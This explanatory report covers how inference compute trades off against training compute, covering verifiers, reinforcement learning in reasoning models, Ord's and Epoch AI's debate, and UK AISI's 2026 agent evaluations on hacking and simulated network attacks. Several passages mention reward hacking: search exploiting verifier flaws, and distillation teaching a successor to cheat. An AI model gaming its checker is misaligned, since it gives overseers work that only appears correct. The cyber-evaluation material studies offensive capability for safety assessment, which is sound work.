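More attempts also don't make up for a checker that accepts wrong answers. If 1% of a model's attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of those plus 5% of the wrong ones, only about one in six accepted answers is right, however many attempts the model makes. Extra attempts just make it more likely that the checker accepts at least one answer. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, warn of the same problem with checkers that test only part of what matters.

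If the user instead picks the answer with the highest score, results can get worse with more attempts, because the model has more chances to produce an answer that the judge overrates. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, derived this in a simplified mathematical model. More attempts always reduced the error when the judge's standard was close to the truth, but when the standard was far off, the error fell at first and then rose. They also found a best number of attempts in experiments with small language models on school maths.

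Even automatic tests can be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same code. The tests for 35 of 122 competitive programming problems rejected solutions known to be correct.

Some dangerous tasks have results that are easy to check, and Villalobos and Atkinson name hacking as a possible example. An attacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked, although failed attempts may alert the target. Extra inference compute may therefore improve hacking sooner than abilities such as research judgement or long-term planning, where a good answer is hard to recognise.

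### When a small model beat a larger one

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model*, compared several ways of using the extra compute. They worked with one of Google's PaLM 2 models on 500 MATH problems, and trained a verifier to estimate, at each step of a solution, how likely the solution was to end up right. The main methods were:

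- **Best-of-N:** the model writes N complete solutions and the verifier chooses among them.
- **Beam search:** the verifier scores unfinished solutions after each step, and the model continues only the most promising ones.
- **Lookahead search:** the same as beam search, except that the model writes a few steps ahead before the verifier scores the current one.
- **Sequential revisions:** a version of the model trained to correct itself rewrites its answer again and again, with its latest attempts in view.

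They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On easy problems, revising one answer worked best, since the first attempt usually took the right approach. Harder problems needed a mixture of revisions and new attempts. Beam search helped on the third and fourth levels, but on easy problems it did worse as its compute budget grew, because it found solutions that exploited flaws in the verifier. Lookahead search used so much extra compute that it generally did worst for a given budget. When the model revised its answers without a way of choosing among the versions, it turned 38% of its right answers into wrong ones.

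Snell and colleagues could match best-of-N with about a quarter of the attempts, for instance 64 instead of 256, by choosing the method according to each problem's difficulty. But they didn't count the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem. The approach saves compute overall only if someone finds a way to estimate difficulty with much less.

They then compared the model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once. Both had the same total compute for training and inference, so the small model could spend what it had saved in training on its answers. Let M be the ratio of the two models' sizes and R the expected number of inference tokens per pretraining token. With 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token and 2 for each generated one, the small model can multiply its inference compute by:

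M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

If the developer expects light use (R = 0.16), the small model gets 258 times its usual inference compute. This multiple falls to 63 at R = 0.79 and to 16 at R = 22, because the developer spreads the saved compute over many more answers.

The small model generally did better than the larger one on easy and medium problems, and on some hard ones when the expected use was light. With heavy use, the larger model did better on hard problems. On the hardest level, no method made much progress with any budget. If a model finds a right solution once in 100,000 attempts, a set of 258 attempts will contain one only 0.3% of the time. The rest of the time, even the best verifier has no right solution to choose. Search can steer a model towards a solution, but only through steps the model can propose.

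The comparison also favoured the small model. The larger one got no search or revisions, and it had trained on the same amount of text, so it was not the best model that could be trained with 14 times the compute. Snell and colleagues also used the correct answers to sort the problems by difficulty, which a user could not do. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later reported that a newer model with one billion parameters could beat one with 405 billion on MATH, a set of competition problems, when the method was chosen to suit the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. This result is unlikely to carry over to tasks that need a lot of knowledge, because a small model can store less of it.

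### The exchange rate in newer models

Since late 2024, developers have trained reasoning models to use many more tokens on an answer, which could have changed the rate at which inference compute replaces training compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) checked this to see whether a proposed treaty's limits on training compute would still restrain capability. The paper combined public test results with estimates of training compute, grouped models by training compute and by total tokens used on a benchmark, and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

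To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million inference tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports that each order of magnitude of training compute replaces 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute, or a factor of 25. But the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both rates fall within the range Villalobos and Atkinson gave for most language tasks, and the lower one is almost the same as Jones's factor of 15.

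The rate may be even lower when measured in compute, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If the models with ten times more training compute had about 3.2 times as many parameters, following the Chinchilla rule, a smaller model generating 14.4 times more tokens would use about 4.6 times more inference compute.

The comparison is observational, because nobody varied one model's training compute while keeping everything else fixed. The groups contain models from different developers and dates, and the models with more training compute may also have had better data or more reinforcement learning. For most closed models, the training compute is an estimate. The old exchange rate is still plausible given these data, but they can't be used to estimate it precisely.

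Ruiloba Portilla also plotted which combinations of training compute and inference tokens reached the same score. These curves are roughly L-shaped, so each kind of compute can replace the other well near the bend, but at either end more of one hardly makes up for less of the other. For models from every half-year period, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks their best scores came at larger token counts than those of older models. Part of the levelling-off may come from the method, because the models that use the most tokens are not always the best ones. The analysis leaves out repeated sampling.

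The same work makes a cleaner comparison between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one took about nine times more training compute, and users can set both to low, medium or high reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer service, the smaller model gained more. This fits what Snell and colleagues found. A small model can catch up on easier tasks by using more tokens, but on hard tasks a well-trained model gains more from each additional token, so a developer needs both kinds of compute.

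### Why heavy use favours small models

The Chinchilla rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it ignores what happens after training. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens that will process T tokens for its users, the total is:

lifetime compute ≈ 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

A smaller model uses less compute on every token it processes, while training it on extra text adds compute only once. When T is large, a developer can therefore save compute overall by training a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends, which researchers call overtraining. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) gives the example of a 13-billion-parameter model that is expected to process 2 trillion tokens in use. A 7-billion-parameter model can reach the same quality if it trains for longer. This takes about 0.7 × 10^22 FLOP more in training but saves 2.4 × 10^22 in use,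 which reduces the total by 17%.

Training a smaller model on more text can make up for its size only up to a point, because a model that is too small can't match a larger model's loss with any amount of text. Using the Chinchilla formula, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that this kind of overtraining could cut inference compute to about a fifth if training compute increased about 16 times.

This is compatible with Snell and colleagues' finding that heavy use favoured the larger model, because they kept the amount of training text fixed and could only increase training compute by adding parameters. In both cases, heavy use makes it worth using more compute in training to avoid using more on every answer. Overtraining is often the better way to add training compute, since it doesn't increase the compute needed to run the model.

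Repeated sampling strengthens the case. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added the number of attempts, k, to the Chinchilla formula:

L(N, D, k) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

Here L is the average negative logarithm of the chance that at least one of the k attempts is right. With a fixed inference budget, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts, so a smaller N raises the second term but lowers the last one. Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Under the fitted formula, the best models are much smaller than under the Chinchilla rule and are trained on far more text.

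They then compared models with equal budgets for training and inference. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters reached 49.9% with the 27 attempts its budget allowed, while the best Chinchilla-type model, with 455 million parameters, reached 27.3% with two. The overtrained models won on all eight tasks. They also won on the three tasks for which the models were fine-tuned, although the formula recommended somewhat less overtraining after fine-tuning. But these models are thousands of times smaller than frontier models, and on three of the eight tasks neither kind reached 2% before fine-tuning. The scores also count any right attempt as a success, so the advantage depends on having a perfect checker to identify the right attempt.

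Developers have moved toward training smaller models on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Meta trained Llama-2-7B on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 tokens per parameter, about 14 times the Chinchilla ratio. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that model size relative to the rule's recommendation has fallen by about half every 15 months.

Smaller models are one reason inference keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that, although developers pay for inference on every use, the price of a given level of capability falls quickly. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the price of reaching a given score on one broad set of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 a year, though other ways of averaging gave factors from 27 to 32,000. Even at the lowest of these rates, an answer that only its developer can afford today would cost 1/27 as much a year later.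 If a dangerous ability first appears through heavy use of inference compute, the developer may have only a year or two before many others can afford it.

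## September 2024 to early 2026: reasoning models and the dispute over reinforcement learning

In most of the experiments from 2021 to 2024, researchers added search or repeated attempts to a model trained to answer briefly. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, which reasoned at length on its own. Scores on hard maths problems rose sharply, and developers had a new way to turn compute into capability. A year later the philosopher Toby Ord argued that developers had already made most of the gains that required little compute. If he is right, alignment researchers have more time than the recent pace of progress suggests.

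### How a model learns to reason at length

OpenAI did not publish o1's training method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek soon published one that gave similar results. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they trained a model called R1-Zero, starting from a pretrained model that had never learned to follow instructions:

1. The model receives a question whose answer a program can check, such as a maths problem with a definite result or a programming task with tests. It writes 16 attempts, each with its reasoning first and its answer last.
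2. The program rewards an attempt for a correct answer and for keeping to the required format. It doesn't judge the reasoning.
3. The program compares each reward with the others in the group: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that every token in an above-average attempt becomes more likely and every token in a below-average attempt less likely, with a limit on how far one step can move the model.

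Suppose all 16 attempts keep to the format but only one is right. The right attempt gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong one gets −0.26, so the model learns a lot from its one success. If 12 are right, each of them gets only +0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. RL therefore depends on pretraining to give the model some chance of success. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 will contain a success.

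The reward does not directly favour long reasoning, but an attempt is more likely to be right if the model checks its steps and tries another approach when it gets stuck, so training makes these habits more common. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer, and the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often while reviewing its work. Over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, its accuracy on AIME, a maths exam for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Late in the run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

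R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, in several stages, including fine-tuning on readable examples and two rounds of RL. DeepSeek let anyone download R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME.

The method worked less well without a reliable way to check answers. DeepSeek used reward models for general questions, but only in the last 400 steps of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. It also did little RL on software engineering because testing each attempt took too long.

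### What o1 and o3 showed

According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME exam and o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. OpenAI also published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, one against the compute used for RL and one against the compute used to answer. In both, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

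The gains varied by task. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o for data analysis, programming and maths, but not for some writing tasks. Choosing the best of several answers also remained a problem. A version of o1 trained further on programming scored 213 points in an international programming olympiad when limited to 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, because it no longer had to pick its best programs.

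In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, test a preview of its next model, o3. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, consists of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results on 100 private puzzles at two levels of compute:

| Attempts per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Estimated cost per puzzle | Score |
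|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 335,000 | $26 | 75.7% |
| 1,024 | 57 million | $4,560 | 87.5% |

With about 172 times more compute, o3 halved its error rate, a gain of only about five percentage points for each tenfold increase. People solved the puzzles for about $5 per puzzle. OpenAI had also trained this preview version of o3 on most of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model. Newer models have since beaten all these scores, but the scores showed that a model could get much better at some tasks without a larger pretraining run.

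### How Ord read the charts

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (October 2025) used OpenAI's two charts to compare the gains from inference compute and RL compute. The original charts had no numbers on their compute axes, but a later version confirmed that each covered a factor of about 100. Across that range, inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line was about half as steep, so the same improvement needed twice as many orders of magnitude of compute. Going from 20% to 80% took about 100 times more inference compute, and would take about 10,000 times more RL compute.

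The 10,000 figure is a round number. Taken literally, a gain of 33 points per 100-fold increase in compute implies an increase of about 4,300-fold. OpenAI's later chart for o1 and o3 showed accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, which implies about 7,400-fold for the same gain.

Ord also compared OpenAI's models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times more RL compute than o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. This fits the pattern, since half an order of magnitude is a factor of about three. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on two other benchmarks, but this is weak evidence. OpenAI had not published GPT-5's RL compute, and Ord inferred a tenfold increase from the pattern itself.

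He then estimated how much more RL compute would match one step in the GPT series, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which used about 100 times more pretraining compute. He took this step to be roughly equal to using 1,000 times more inference compute, based on work by Jones and by Villalobos and Atkinson. Doubling the orders of magnitude, as before, gives 1,000², or a million times more RL compute.

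Squaring the exchange rate also squares any error in it, so the result is very sensitive to the starting figure:

| Inference increase that matches 100 times more pretraining | RL increase needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times (Ord's figure) | 1,000,000 times |
| 225 times (Jones's rate from Hex, applied twice) | about 50,000 times |
| 100 times (the low end of Villalobos and Atkinson's range for step-by-step reasoning) | 10,000 times |

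Even the lowest figure is a very large increase. But the calculation combines a board game, a range estimated from older language models and two charts of a maths exam, so it can't establish how much compute a general increase in capability requires, even to within a factor of 100.

Ord says the poor returns fit how little a model learns from RL compute. In pretraining, the model gets a correction for every token. In RL, it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP. If that handicap were constant, RL would need 10,000 times more compute to reach any given score, but each further tenfold increase would add as many points as before, so the line would be just as steep. A flatter line requires RL to become less efficient as it proceeds, which could happen because the model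 stops learning from a problem once it always solves it.

### Why RL was cheap at first

Despite these returns, RL improved the first reasoning models with little additional compute because developers had started with so little RL. DeepSeek's RL for R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. In Ord's example, o1's RL adds 1% to training compute and o3's adds 10%. The table extends his example, counting pretraining compute as 1.

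| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total for ten times more RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

If Ord's rate holds, each row brings the same benefit as roughly tripling inference compute. The first steps require almost no extra compute, while the later ones require nearly ten times the total training compute. A chart from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggested that its Grok 4 had already reached the third row in July 2025. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind and might get one or two more jumps in reasoning ability. To increase RL a millionfold from there, xAI would have to replace each of its 200,000 GPUs with five data centres as large as the one that trained Grok 4.

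This leaves inference compute, which must be spent again on every use. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord had compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early reasoning model from Anthropic, with the model it was probably built from. When their answers were the same length, RL had improved the score only slightly. Most of the gain came from chains of thought about 30 times longer, which RL had taught the model to use well. If this holds generally, developers pay for RL training once, but getting most of its benefit requires users to pay for extra inference compute on every question.

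Ord concluded that compute would contribute less to progress and that timelines to very capable AI should lengthen. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion from February 2026, he argued that gains from every kind of compute scaling can last only a limited time because they need exponentially growing inputs. He expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He also said that RL mainly improves abilities with checkable rewards.

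### Falling costs and thin data

Epoch AI replied the same month. It agreed that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that when extra inference can solve a task, it's often more efficient than extra RL. But it disputed how long those longer outputs would stay expensive and how much anyone could conclude from OpenAI's charts.

Epoch AI used FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, to illustrate how fast the cost of a given level of performance falls. In April 2025, the small reasoning model o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs overall fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost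 $500 in two years. Cheaper chips contribute to the decline, as do smaller models trained on the reasoning of larger ones.

On ARC-AGI-1 the cost fell much faster. ARC Prize, quoted by Willison, put the o3 preview at about $4,500 per puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher at $11.64, a reduction by a factor of about 390. But o3's cost is an estimate based on another model's price per token, and the preview used a very wasteful method to gain its last few points. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, since small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them and tend to be less reliable elsewhere.

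These falling costs weaken Ord's forecast. At Epoch AI's rate, a user who spends the same amount per task gets next year what would cost 5 to 10 times as much today. By Ord's own figure for inference, that raises a benchmark score by 20 to 30 percentage points in the steep part of its curve. Falling costs do less to answer his point about the most capable systems, because developers keep moving to harder tasks, and anyone running the newest model on the hardest tasks still pays the initial price.

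Some of the increase in spending is harmless because it comes from models taking on bigger tasks. Suppose an AI system does an hour of skilled work for $5 where a person would charge $100. If a newer system does a ten-hour job for $50, the bill is ten times higher but still 5% of what the person would charge. The increase becomes a problem only when the cost rises relative to human work. This clearly happened with the o3 preview, because the puzzles stayed the same and the larger run cost about 900 times as much as a person. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro cost little more than twice as much as a person.

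Epoch AI's other objection is that Ord measured his slopes from a few points on charts that OpenAI had published without details. A better training method could also make the RL line steeper. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the budget, and has probably become more efficient since. RL also makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference, so measuring RL by the inference it replaces understates what it adds.

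### What controlled experiments found

Experiments with published settings are a better test of how RL scales than OpenAI's charts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of 53,000 maths problems. They held back 1,000 problems and measured how often the model solved them as training went on. The success rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

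R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

C is RL compute, R0 is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the rate climbs. In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the success rate over the next 50,000. For RL on one kind of problem, this is close to how well developers can predict pretraining loss.

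The curve supports Ord's view that returns run out. In one set of runs, B was about 2 for the best method. At that value, a ninefold increase in compute takes the model from 10% to 90% of its possible gain, and further compute adds very little. OpenAI's line for o1 and o3, however, kept rising as compute grew by a factor of 10,000. Perhaps OpenAI kept adding harder problems, which would have raised the ceiling as training went on, but it hasn't published enough to check.

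Yet the ceiling also moved when Khatri and colleagues changed other things:

- With an earlier version of the method, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%.
- Removing problems from training once the model solved them at least 90% of the time also raised it.
- Allowing outputs of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling.
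- A much larger model overtook the small one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

Some methods that looked best in short runs had lower ceilings than others, so a developer could easily pick the wrong one from early results. There is probably no fixed exchange rate between RL and other compute, because the rate depends on the training method and a better pretrained model gets more from the same RL. However, the result for longer outputs supports Ord's claim that much of the benefit of RL comes with using more compute per answer.

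These experiments are also limited, because the held-back problems came from the same collection as the training problems and the runs didn't include agents working through long tasks. Khatri and colleagues also saw gains on other maths tests, but they didn't try to predict how far RL on one kind of task improves another.

Ord is right that developers could scale up RL so quickly only because they started from almost nothing, and that they cannot do this again. His figure of 10,000 comes from two early models on one exam, and his figure of a million is a guess based on it. His argument rules out one source of fast progress but doesn't show that overall progress will slow, because better methods and new training problems can make up for some of the loss. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen faster since 2024 than before, although Ord's forecast is for 2027 and later. It would be unwise to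 count on extra years for alignment work because of this argument alone.

### If the compute goes into deployment

Even if capability grows at the same rate, it matters where developers use the extra inference compute. In an essay that Forethought published in February 2025, Ord described two scenarios. In the first, developers use most of it to answer users' questions.

A company that has trained a model can use the same chips to run a very large number of copies. If each task takes 100 times more inference compute, the company can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. The first systems that match people at a job might cost more than the people. Researchers could then study these systems, and governments could see what they do, before they were cheap enough to change the economy. A thief who stole the model's parameters would also have to pay for the inference compute.

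Falling costs limit how long this period lasts. A system that costs 100 times too much for general use would become affordable in two to three years if costs fell 5- to 10-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives, or in about nine months if they fell as fast as they did on ARC-AGI-1. That time is useful for alignment work, provided that outside researchers get access and the developer can pay for enough tests.

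However, a company could still run many copies. If it can run a million copies of an ordinary model, it can run 10,000 copies each using 100 times the compute, and it may keep them for its own AI research, as Villalobos and Atkinson expected. The high price would then delay widespread use without delaying when AI systems start helping to build their successors. An alignment method has to work before the company gives them that job, even if the public can't afford the system until years later.

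### If the compute goes into training

In Ord's other scenario, the developer uses the extra inference compute internally to train better models. It lets a model reason for a long time (amplification), then trains the next model on the best results (distillation). If this works, the new model can give answers of similar quality with much less reasoning, and the developer repeats the process with the new model.

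Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero showed how far this can go. Like Jones's Hex players, it combined a network with search, and the search found better moves than the network could suggest alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves chosen by the search and the winners of the games, which made the next search stronger. After 72 hours of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, its Elo rating was 5,185 with search, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network reached 3,055, about the level of a professional, so distillation had given it much of the skill but far from all of it.

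DeepSeek used a simpler form of the same process to train R1. It had a partly trained version write several solutions to each of many problems, kept about 600,000 that were correct and readable, and used them as training data for the next stage. It also trained smaller models to imitate R1's reasoning, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that they reasoned better than their ordinary versions. These results show that one round of the process can work for language models, but not that repeated rounds can keep producing gains as large as AlphaGo Zero's.

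Ord doubts that anyone can be sure of this. The gains might level off after a few rounds, or each round might need a larger model or years of engineering. The rules of Go also determine who has won, whereas most work has no such check. Without a reliable check, the developer may select impressive mistakes and train the next model to repeat them. Reward hacking could be passed on in the same way, because if a checker accepts an answer that cheats, distillation trains the next model to cheat from the start. The process should therefore work best in maths and programming, where answers are easier to check, and those are also the skills a company needs to automate its AI research.

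This scenario leaves less time for alignment. A round of amplification and distillation may be much faster than a new pretraining run, and outsiders may see none of the models in between. In the earlier illustration, the time horizon took about 13 months to reach the danger threshold. If repeated distillation inside one company cut the doubling time from four months to two, the time horizon would reach the threshold in less than seven months, while outsiders who saw only released models would still expect 13.

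Companies will probably use extra inference compute in both ways, and each use helps the other. An answer that takes a lot of compute to produce can become training data for a model that later gives a similar answer with less compute. The price of released models would then be a poor guide to how much time remains, because prices could fall while the company's unreleased models moved further ahead. Ord therefore recommends that companies disclose the capabilities of their current models, including unreleased ones, and their immediate plans to increase those capabilities.

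## 2026: agents do more when given larger token budgets

A company can disclose only the capabilities its tests reveal, and most tests cap the tokens a model may use. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran agents with much higher caps than usual. The agents solved harder tasks, and newer models generally gained more than older ones. Progress in hacking also looked faster when the tests allowed more tokens. Forecasts based on ordinary tests may therefore overestimate how much time is left for alignment work.

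### How AISI raised the caps

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks. Three came from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), with release dates from May 2025 to March 2026. The team added AISI's earlier results on two hacking tests, which covered ten and five models and included Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Each model made five attempts at every task in each condition, using the same simple agent program. The set-up differed from ordinary tests in three ways:

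- **Larger budgets.** An attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens on the main benchmarks and 50 or 100 million on the hacking tests.
- **Context compaction.** A model can keep only a limited amount of text in view, about 200,000 tokens for the most limited of these models. When an attempt reached 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary of its earlier steps, and the program replaced those steps with the summary so that the model could carry on.
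- **Resubmission.** The model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. A separate model ended the attempt if it judged three answers in a row to be equivalent.

On the main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues ran every task under two feedback conditions. Without feedback, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. With "oracle feedback", the feedback showed whether the answer was right, and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer. In both conditions, agents working on programming and maths could run code and read the results.

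An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model didn't identify which one was right. This inflates the results obtained without feedback. When only the first or the last answer counted, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

### Where scores kept rising

The table shows the average gain when the token budget increases from the largest that published tests usually allow to the largest in the study. The last column divides this gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

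| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (jobs at a computer's command line) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
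| SWE-Bench Pro (real software problems) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (hard medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench shows a small total gain only because its usual token budget was already close to the study's cap. For each tenfold increase in budget, its score rose nearly as much as FrontierMath's. The FrontierMath figure is the least reliable because it comes from 12 problems, the gains differed widely between models, and newer models may have seen some of the problems in training.

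McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether each curve was still rising at the cap. They measured the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope at the cap = [score(cap) − score(cap / 2)] / log10(2)

A gain of less than one point per tenfold increase in token budget counted as a plateau. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, as were all ten on AISI's short hacking exercises. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the newer ones kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six levelled off before 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, perhaps because the task depends on medical knowledge that a model either has or lacks. The automatic grader or the agent program could also explain the plateau.

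A plateau doesn't always mean the model has reached its limit. Without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on every main benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept giving the same answer. A better method might have led it to a different answer. On TerminalBench, about a third of the attempts without feedback ran out of tokens.

### Retries and feedback

Letting models give further answers within an attempt raised scores on all five main benchmarks, from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback made a large difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools. Further answers added 25 points there with feedback and 9 without. The difference was much smaller on SWE-Bench Pro (16 points with feedback and 13 without) and statistically unclear on the other three benchmarks. One likely reason is that an agent that can run its code already gets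 much of the information it needs.

*Interaction Scaling* (2026) shows how much that information can matter. It compared ways of using tokens on 15 hard programming tasks with one model, Claude Sonnet 4. With 1,000 tokens, writing several solutions and taking the best one passed 80% of the tasks, while an agent that revised its code after feedback passed 58%. With 5,000 tokens the agent was ahead, 93% to 78%, so anyone who tested only at 1,000 tokens would have chosen the weaker method for larger budgets. With 20,000 tokens the agent passed nearly all the tasks, whereas the model reached 87% at best when it only reasoned for longer.

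### What newer models do with the tokens

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that larger token budgets used to make little difference because older models lost track of what they had done, or couldn't recover from a mistake, and soon stopped making progress. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

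McFadyen and colleagues looked at individual tasks on the five main benchmarks and AISI's hacking exercises to find out what had improved. Newer models could solve more of the tasks on all six, counting a task only if the model solved it in at least two attempts. They were also more reliable on the tasks they could solve, except on HealthBench, but they needed fewer tokens per solution on only four of the six. A large budget therefore matters more for a newer model mainly because it can make use of the tokens on more hard tasks. However, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

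### Simulated network attacks

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 in two simulated networks, where an agent has to complete a long series of steps in order. Performance rose log-linearly with the token budget, with no plateau observed. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%. These gains required no special skill from the person running the agent.

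Newer models also did better with the same token budget. In the simulated company network, which has 32 steps, the average at 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run completed 22 steps, which AISI estimated would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for all 32. In the other simulation, an industrial control system with seven steps, the best models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third.

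Mythos Preview, released two months after the newest of these models, was the first to complete both simulations. AISI later reported that no model completed the company network simulation with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

### Tokens and human working time

Long tasks tend to need more tokens than short ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, compares the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it, across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's hacking tasks. Tokens and time follow a power law, with a lot of scatter. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the agent fails them even if it could have solved them with more tokens.

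AISI gives the exponent as roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but does not specify whether it describes tokens as a function of time or time as a function of tokens. In its example, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. The table shows what each reading of the exponent would imply, assuming a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens and a work week is 40 hours.

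| Relation | One-hour task | One-week task |
|---|---|---|
| tokens ∝ time^0.7 | 88,000 | 1.2 million |
| tokens ∝ time^1.0 | 300,000 | 12 million |
| time ∝ tokens^0.7, so tokens ∝ time^1.43 | 1.7 million | 340 million |
| AISI's example | millions | billions |

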